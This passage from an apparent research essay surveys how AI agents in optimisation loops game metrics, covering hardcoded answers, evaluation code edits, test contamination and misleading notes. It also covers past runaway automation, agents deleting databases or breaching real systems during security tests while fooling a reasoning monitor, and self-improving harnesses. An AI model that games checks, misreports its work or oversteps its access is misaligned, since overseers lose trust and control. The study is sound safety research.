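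More recent work confirms the problem in newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. The largest possible gain is roughly

*σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(*pM*))),

where *σ* is the spread in the true quality of answers, *K* is the pressure measured as KL, *M* is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), more pressure can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

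More data raises the ceiling only slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. The measured peaks fitted the square-root-of-logarithm pattern well, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

Updating the proxy doesn't always help much. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps in every round, despite updates between rounds. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more resistant to over-optimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they give a score do better than simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage often shrinks or reverses when a model trains against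 them.

In agent loops, a metric can diverge from the goal much more suddenly. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up GPU programs in greedy loops. In three runs traced step by step, held-out performance moved with the score until the agent made a change that suited only the tested settings. After that, the score kept rising, but held-out performance fell below its starting level or the program gave wrong results. In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for the benchmark case. The final program was about eight times as fast as the original on that case but 10% slower on the held-out case.

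A single edit caused that fall, so a smooth curve fitted to the early steps would not have predicted it. The drift also depends on the agent. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two agents on the same loop and found that one hardcoded answers in all three of its runs, while the other never did.

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that modifies itself. The changes it accepted raised its score by an average of 0.0064 on the tasks used to select them, but the final versions scored 0.0486 lower on new tasks. The test sets were small, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

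### When is more pressure harmless?

Proxies often work well in practice, which seems hard to reconcile with these theorems. Google's data-centre simulator agreed with the live system, and in Gallego's experiment the gains of 37 of 53 winning programs carried over to the held-out case.

Borthwick (2026) reports another favourable result in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*. He evolved agents for a coding benchmark using only 100 training examples, and for a literature-search benchmark using only 66. On held-out problems, his agents took 11 of the 12 places on the leaderboards' cost-quality frontiers. The system drew a fresh random batch of examples each round, which makes it harder for a candidate to win by suiting one batch. It also ran only about 600 to 800 evaluations per search, so the optimisation pressure may have been too low to cause much drift.

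The theorems allow for such successes, because an imperfect metric does harm only if its errors change which candidates are chosen. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a metric that overstates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so it is safe however hard it is optimised. Independent, light-tailed errors waste part of the search but don't reverse its gains. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation also stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, as it would if a few candidates were so much better than the rest that no error could hide them.

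Small errors in a metric can do great damage if they occur at the highest scores. In one synthetic test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy matched the true reward except at the very top of its range. This mismatch eventually made the true reward fall as best-of-*n* drew more answers.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another example, in which an agent receives a large reward for reaching a final goal and then needs a very long time to reach it again. If the metric also gives a twentieth of that reward for every step the agent spends at an intermediate stage, the agent gets the highest average score by staying at that stage forever.

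The metric can also rise without any progress towards the goal. Wahi describes a real system in which a revised prompt raised a model judge's approval of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured. The system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Past success with a metric may also be weak evidence of how it will work with much more capable agents. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a fixed metric based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They assume that most of the outcomes such an agent could bring about are far worse than the present. Ruling out the bad ones would then take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and an agent of limited ability is useful.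 If they are right, proxies would work well for years before they failed.

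## How often do agents game their metrics?

Published rates of metric gaming range from zero to nearly 100% of an agent's runs, depending heavily on the task and on what the researchers count as gaming.

Recent studies have documented at least five kinds:

- Exploiting the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, gave agents a prediction task in which every test case had near-copies in the training data. Many agents copied the answers across instead of learning a pattern that would work on new cases.
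- Memorising the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked an agent to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent submitted a table of stored answers to the test programs.
- Altering the measurement. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, describe an early trial in which an agent changed the evaluation code to raise its score.
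- Substituting easier work. Another of their agents had to train a raw language model. After several failures, it submitted a finished model that the developer had already trained.
- Reporting selectively. In BaitBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 95 runs that both judges counted as gaming. Its notes presented the shortcut as a successful method in 74 of them and questioned its validity in one.

Newer models seem to report more honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But in Epoch's test, Fable 5 mentioned its lucky reruns only in passing.

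### Passing the tests without building the program

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a hidden test checks both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes every test in both sets.

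Zhao and colleagues measure gaming by

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents of all strengths passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In bad cases, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by 27 to 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. This figure tracks the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

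One reason for the growth may be that the visible tests covered less of the larger programs. The longest jobs had an average of 54 visible tests and the shortest had 53, although the reference programs for the longest jobs were about nine times as long. The number of ways features can interact also grows much faster than the number of features.

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step of the search, and it never disappeared. The largest gaps often grew as the search went on. With a loop like autoresearch, the typical gap stayed fairly flat but above zero.

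In an earlier study by the same team, agents had 100 steps to speed up GPU programs. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better visible score was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement. After 100 steps, the gap was 58 points. The team suggests that agents find most of the real improvements early, and that later steps increasingly produce changes that only help the score. However, the study measured real improvement by running each program inside a full training job, where a small speed-up could easily go undetected, so some of those changes may have been real speed-ups.

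The compiler that relied on a table of memorised test answers passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent wrote the table, but the search's selection rule made it the final result, dropping the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

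### Cheating or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the features couldn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

SpecBench also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The compiler handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, a fault that its developers' tests never checked for. Nobody had optimised this compiler against SpecBench, so a gap of that size can come from an ordinary omission in testing.

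Another experiment added visible tests that combined features, which gave agents a reason to make the features work together. On the database job, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other jobs, which suggests that the agents could not make the features work together there even when the score rewarded it.

The gap is therefore a good measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent meant to game the score. Someone who only wants working software can ignore the agent's intent, since the program fails either way. Intent matters more to someone deciding how much access to give the agent.

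Some of the test-data contamination in PostTrainBench looks accidental, and some looks deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained models on a public dataset whose "train" section contained the test questions, which looks like a careless mistake. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed only the function names, which is much harder to explain as an accident.

Other counts also mix deliberate and unintentional gaming. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined attempts at GSO, a benchmark for speeding up software, and classed 30% of the solutions as reward hacks. In 18% of attempts, the exploit also passed the correctness tests. Their examples include deleting features to make a program look faster, but also overfitting to the test inputs, which an agent can do without meaning to.

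### When the shortcut is optional

BaitBench comes closer to measuring what agents choose to do, because an honest solution is always available. Agents work in a loop modelled on autoresearch, editing one file to improve a prediction score. They can see the test answers but may not use them. Each of the three tasks contains a shortcut that raises the visible score and fails on a hidden dataset:

- In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as one user. An agent can look up that user's past results instead of learning how the measured features predict the outcome.
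- In another, the test rows are near-copies of training rows with identical answers.
- In the last, the answers are coin flips. There is nothing to learn, so the honest result is about 50%, and a higher score on the visible test comes from luck or from fitting that particular test.

Seven agents completed 1,258 runs. Two language models each classified every run, on average labelling 57.1% as gaming. In half of the runs, the instructions warned agents not to rely on leaked or duplicated data or other shortcuts.

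| Agent | All runs | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. It gamed the metric in 46.8% of the other 79.

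The task affected the rate of gaming more than the choice of agent did. Agents gamed the shared-source task in 82.5% of runs, the near-copies task in 72.5% and the coin-flip task in 16.3%. The rate also fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset makes the intended pattern easier to learn. The shared-source task was an exception, perhaps because looking up the source remained the easiest way to get a high score.

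The judges' broad definition of gaming includes any program that does well on the visible test and badly on the hidden one because of the shortcut, even if the agent never intended that. In the shared-source task, the basic instructions didn't tell agents that the program would have to work for new sources. A shop that wants to predict what its existing customers will spend should use each customer's history, so some of the "gaming" without the warning was arguably sensible modelling. The warning named duplication and shared sources as invalid, so the runs that included it are better evidence, and their gaming rate was still 54.0%.

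The agents often knew about the problem. Another language model read what they had written in the 681 runs that both judges counted as gaming. The agent showed some awareness in 92.4% of these runs, including those where it only made general remarks about overfitting. In 59.3%, it identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 16.6%, it explicitly questioned the method and submitted the result anyway.

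These rates come from tasks designed to tempt agents to cheat, and agents in ordinary loops can cheat much less often. Prasad and colleagues also ran the original autoresearch with five agents and found no cheating, even when they set impossible targets or told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. In Anthropic's August study of automated researchers, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of transcripts.

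### Different agents in the same loop

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* compares two agents more cleanly, on a real product. The task was to use an error-prone speech transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a learner had recited, and to split the transcript by verse. Claude Code (with Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each had three runs with the same instructions and budget.

Both agents found the same basic method. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average error of 0.078, and refused to write special cases for single recordings. Codex ran up to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, largely by memorising answers. Its final programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none.

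The instructions did not forbid hardcoding, and the evaluator made it easy by printing the correct answer after every miss. The researchers then set aside 107 of the 258 recordings as a hidden test, told both agents about it, stopped printing the answers and isolated each run from the others. Codex no longer hardcoded anything. On the hidden recordings, its average error in finding and splitting verses was 0.085, lower than Claude's 0.121, although in one run it mistook ordinary speech for recitation.

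The agent that had gamed the metric therefore also had the better underlying method, but the gaming made this impossible to see from the score. Because the researchers changed four things at once, the experiment can't show which change stopped the hardcoding. They also decline to treat the difference as a trait of either agent, which seems right because each agent had only three runs on one task.

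PostTrainBench compares more agents. Each has ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark, such as a set of coding problems. Afterwards, a language model audits the agent's code and data. If it finds test questions in the training data or the use of a forbidden model, the run gets the untrained model's score.

When Rank and colleagues added more agents to the leaderboard, the audit flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs, or one run in seven, and still had the highest average score. Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with no flags. Other leaderboards have adopted similar penalties. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* sets the score to zero for any trial in which an agent exploits a loophole, most often by finding the solution online.

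### Does it help to tell agents not to cheat?

In BaitBench, the warning reduced gaming by only 6.2 percentage points on average. Most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, though this could be due to chance.

The warning had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. In matched pairs of runs where the agent gamed the metric both with and without the warning, the share in which it explicitly questioned its method rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it. When Prasad and colleagues also made agents label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, the gaming rate barely changed. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, it was 55.6% without the labels and 56.3% with them.

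Self-criticism also gave mixed results in Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, where agents reviewed their own search for signs of gaming whenever the score improved. The share of gamed results fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Bans on particular actions may work better than a request to use good judgement. In a small trial, Prasad and colleagues ran PostTrainBench with and without its rules against specific kinds of cheating. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with the rules and in four of the five without them. The runs differed in length and in the model being trained, so the evidence is only suggestive.

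An agent can also lose track of a ban during a long run. One PostTrainBench agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid models. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it did so. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

Newer models seem to follow such instructions more reliably. Anthropic tests its models on coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly and counts how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the cheating rates for that model and Opus 4.6. All Things How gives those for Opus 4.7.

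| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default, but telling it not to cheat cut that rate by almost three-quarters. So a developer can make a model more obedient without changing what it does when nobody mentions cheating, and a person who sets up a loop and forgets the instruction doesn't benefit from the improvement.

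### Do more capable agents game more?

Results from SpecBench and BaitBench seem to conflict on whether more capable agents game their metrics more. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps. In BaitBench, Opus 4.6 gamed the most, and it also received the most flags in PostTrainBench. Rank and colleagues argue from their results that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit.

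The benchmarks mostly measure different failures. An agent usually gets a large gap in SpecBench by building a program whose parts don't work together, and a stronger model is better at completing the program. To game BaitBench, an agent has to notice a pattern in the data and build a working method around it, which a weaker agent may not manage. Greater capability should therefore reduce accidental gaps but help agents find deliberate exploits.

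But capability doesn't explain the differences between agents very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was never flagged in PostTrainBench but gamed 62.2% of its BaitBench runs. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in BaitBench but used the widest range of tricks in PostTrainBench. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and cheated less on the impossible tasks. How a developer trains a model, and what the task makes easy, probably matter at least as much as capability. A low gaming rate on somebody else's benchmark is therefore a poor reason to pick an agent for a new loop.

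Developers have become more careful about what low rates mean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a large improvement would be surprising, because OpenAI probably trained Astra much like GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out less than two months earlier and had serious problems with gaming. That argument is speculative, since outsiders don't know how the training differed. In an exchange reproduced in *GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI employee agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment but maintained that Astra is "in some real sense" more aligned than Sol.

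### Does learning to game lead to other misbehaviour?

Developers can accidentally train a model to game its metrics. Language models learn to use tools partly through reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, which also rewards them for exploiting any loophole in the scoring. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on a coding benchmark rose 20% over a weekend. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and the team traced the gain to old version histories left in the test environments.

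MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to game its tasks, then trained it on some of the environments that Anthropic uses for its real models (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They found that learning to game the tasks could lead to "egregious emergent misalignment", meaning serious misbehaviour that the training had never directly rewarded. This effect was weaker when the training prompts presented gaming as acceptable, which suggests that the danger comes partly from the model learning to see itself as a rule-breaker.

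The researchers supplied the information about gaming themselves, so their experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens by accident. The effect may also depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI's researchers found it harder than expected to make models learn gaming there through reinforcement learning. Qwen 3 models tended not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. Spread between coding problems is narrower than the spread Anthropic found, but a habit that doesn't carry over even to the next coding problem seems less likely to turn into sabotage or deception elsewhere.

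## In what ways can optimisation run away?

Optimisation runs away when a loop's effects grow faster, or spread further, than its supervisors can notice and stop. People can usually throw the result away when an agent games a metric, but they may not get the chance here. Optimisation can run away in four ways: losses can build up before anyone acts, two automated systems can push each other to extremes, an agent can act outside the system it is supposed to change, or an agent can improve agents, so that each version helps to build a better one. The first two don't require AI, and their best-documented examples involve simple programs with fixed rules.

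### Speed

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

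1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the old code again.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code, which reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
3. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
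4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server ran Power Peg and, without a working counter, kept sending out small orders after the customers' orders were complete.
5. Staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and its figures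 lagged when trading was heavy.

The loss in a case like this is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time taken to stop it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main programs followed their owners' instructions. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 index of US shares), worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the company's program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time.

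The fund's program in effect used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. The proxy failed because high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them on. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

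By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many automated traders had paused or withdrawn, and some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this study, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

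AI agents have caused losses even faster, though on a much smaller scale. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent had an access token with very broad permissions, the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The company eventually recovered the data, according to TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database*, which also warns that some details come from the agent's explanation.

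Two months earlier, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde had misread a request for a small donation and sent a stranger all its holdings of one cryptocurrency, worth $441,000 (OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026)). Such transfers are irreversible. Neither agent was running an optimisation loop, and each did its damage in a single action. But nobody can step in within nine seconds, so only a check already in place could have helped.

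### Interaction

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the listings and worked out the cause, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

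0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Starting from the price that Eisen first saw, the two ratios give:

| Cycle | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 2 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 3 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

The actual listing that Eisen saw at the third stage was $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the predicted price. At this rate the price doubles about every three days and would take about 51 days to rise from $135 to the peak of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

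Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if anyone ordered one, so it needed a margin. The prices rose without limit because the product of the two ratios was above 1 and neither seller had set a maximum. If bordeebook had also charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

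A seller who tested its own rule against a fixed rival price would have found nothing wrong. Optimisation loops can have the same problem. Their behaviour is harder to predict if agents keep changing their rules, because there is no constant ratio to multiply. Agents built on the same few models might also react to news in the same way. Tobias Adrian, a senior economist at the International Monetary Fund, warned in July 2026 of herding and flash crashes as market participants adopt AI (*Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026)).

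### Spread

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

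Finding the secret was in effect the metric, and the models pursued it for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was targeting a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

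Anthropic first described three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought then that they were closer to operational failures, and that the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic instead attributed them to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to complete the task. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make the real internet more obvious, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

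Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal anything. A hard task and carelessness about boundaries can therefore be enough to make an agent break out of its assigned system, even without a hidden aim.

This is a company's judgement of its own models, although Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for the most extreme actions, but the PocketOS agent was doing routine work when it used a token to reach systems outside its task. The problem can also occur without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and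 still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic did not find one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026, until August, because its first search missed the relevant transcripts. A new monitor that checks models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. In a simulated copy of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

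### Self-improvement

An optimisation loop can also work on an agent's code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that does this with two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score it can see on a task, such as training a model to make predictions. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system runs the new version several times on every task and grades it by its average hidden score. If the grade beats the best so far, the outer agent edits the new version next.

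Every version has the same budget for each task, so a higher grade should come from better use of the money. The outer loop changes only the harness, the code that controls the model's tools, memory and search. The research agent always uses Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent always uses Claude Opus 4.7.

In eight days, AIDE² produced 100 versions, including the original, and accepted seven rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two other runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

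The original research agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one, version 85, divides its effort among five styles of solution. Version 85 also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the outside benchmarks, leaving more of the budget for new attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

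| Agent | Programming contests | Machine-learning competitions | Weather forecasting | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 |
| Engineers' agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 |

Higher is better in every column. Version 85 did at least as well as the engineers' agent in all four, though its lead in machine-learning research is well within the margin of error. Most of the gains had come by version 47. After that, only the programming contest scores clearly improved.

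The new agents also gamed their metrics less. On GPU programs, another kind of task that the loop hadn't used for selection, the gaming rate fell from 55% (21 of 38) to 32% (12 of 38). The sample is small, so some of the drop may be luck. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is a reminder, added to every coding prompt, that a hidden test will score the solution.

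These results don't show that an improved agent is better at improving agents, because the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the main run. To test this, the researchers had version 47 do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps and the engineers' agent do it in three more, all starting from the same research agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. Runs with version 47 got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each are too few to tell whether either agent was better at improving agents.

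### Why the gains might accelerate or fade

Suppose each round of self-improvement makes an agent 10% better at finding improvements, but the remaining improvements are 20% harder to find. Each gain is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as large as the one before. The gains shrink, and their total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, times the first gain, however long the loop runs. If each round instead made the agent 30% better, the factor would be 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, and every gain would be larger than the last. As with the booksellers' prices, whether the gains grow or shrink depends on whether the product is above or below 1.

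Computing also limits the pace. In AIDE², testing a new version took much more computing than proposing one. If testing takes 90% of each round, an agent that came up with changes instantly would shorten the round by only a tenth. Small gains also take many runs to tell apart from noise. If the loop accepts a useless rewrite, later rewrites build on it. A better agent can save some of this computing by choosing its experiments well, but it still has to run them.

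Keeping the model fixed also limits how far optimisation can go, because a harness can only make better use of what the model can already do. Even so, a better harness may improve results a lot. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in version 85's harness scored 1,858 in the programming contests, more than the much stronger Fable 5 in the original harness (1,796). But in the machine-learning competitions, the new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance. Once there is little left to improve in a harness, further progress needs a better model, and training one takes far more computation than rewriting a harness.

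### Could self-improvement escape control?

The strongest argument that optimisation could run away is that an AI company can change the model itself. It can have agents improve the harness, the training methods and the programs that run on its chips, and gains in these areas multiply. For example, three gains of 10% make the whole process 33% more efficient. Agents have already made part of Gemini's training faster and improved the safety training of a model more capable than themselves. People still do some of the research, which slows down the rest. If agents did all of it, better agents could produce still better ones, and run more copies of them, without waiting for people.

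People could lose control long before progress became explosive. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of version 85 improve its performance and which are useless leftovers, even though it came from only seven accepted rewrites. A company that accepted hundreds of such changes a week would understand its own agents even less, and those agents might treat boundaries as carelessly as Mythos 5 did.

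The strongest argument that self-improvement will level off is that agents find the easy improvements early and then slow down. AIDE² made most of its outside gains by version 47, and version 47 was not clearly better at improving agents than the one it would have replaced. Agents also did poorly at inventing new methods in the tests by Prime Intellect and Epoch. A new model may bring another burst of gains, but these would run out too. Experiments would also still need chips and electricity, which take time to supply however clever the agents are.

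For a loop that rewrites only a harness, levelling off fits the evidence better. The evidence is much weaker for a company that automates all its research, since every plateau so far comes from a process in which agents did only part of the work. A few measurements could help to settle the question:

| Measurement | If gains accelerate | If gains level off |
|---|---|---|
| Give each new version the job of rewriting agents, at equal cost and over many runs | Each version does the job better than the last | Later versions do it equally well |
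| Track the improvement per dollar on outside tasks | It rises from round to round | It falls until a new model arrives |
| Hold a company's computing constant | Its research keeps speeding up | Its research slows down |
| Ask agents to invent training methods without seeing the human ones | Their methods match or beat the best human ones | They mostly refine known methods |

A company would also have to track how many accepted changes its staff can explain and how long they take to review each one. If an optimisation loop accepts changes faster than people can understand them, its supervisors are losing control, even if every gain is small.

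## Which technical safeguards work?

Some safeguards work even when nobody has time to study each change. The best-tested one is to keep the evaluator where the agent can't edit it.

### Before the run

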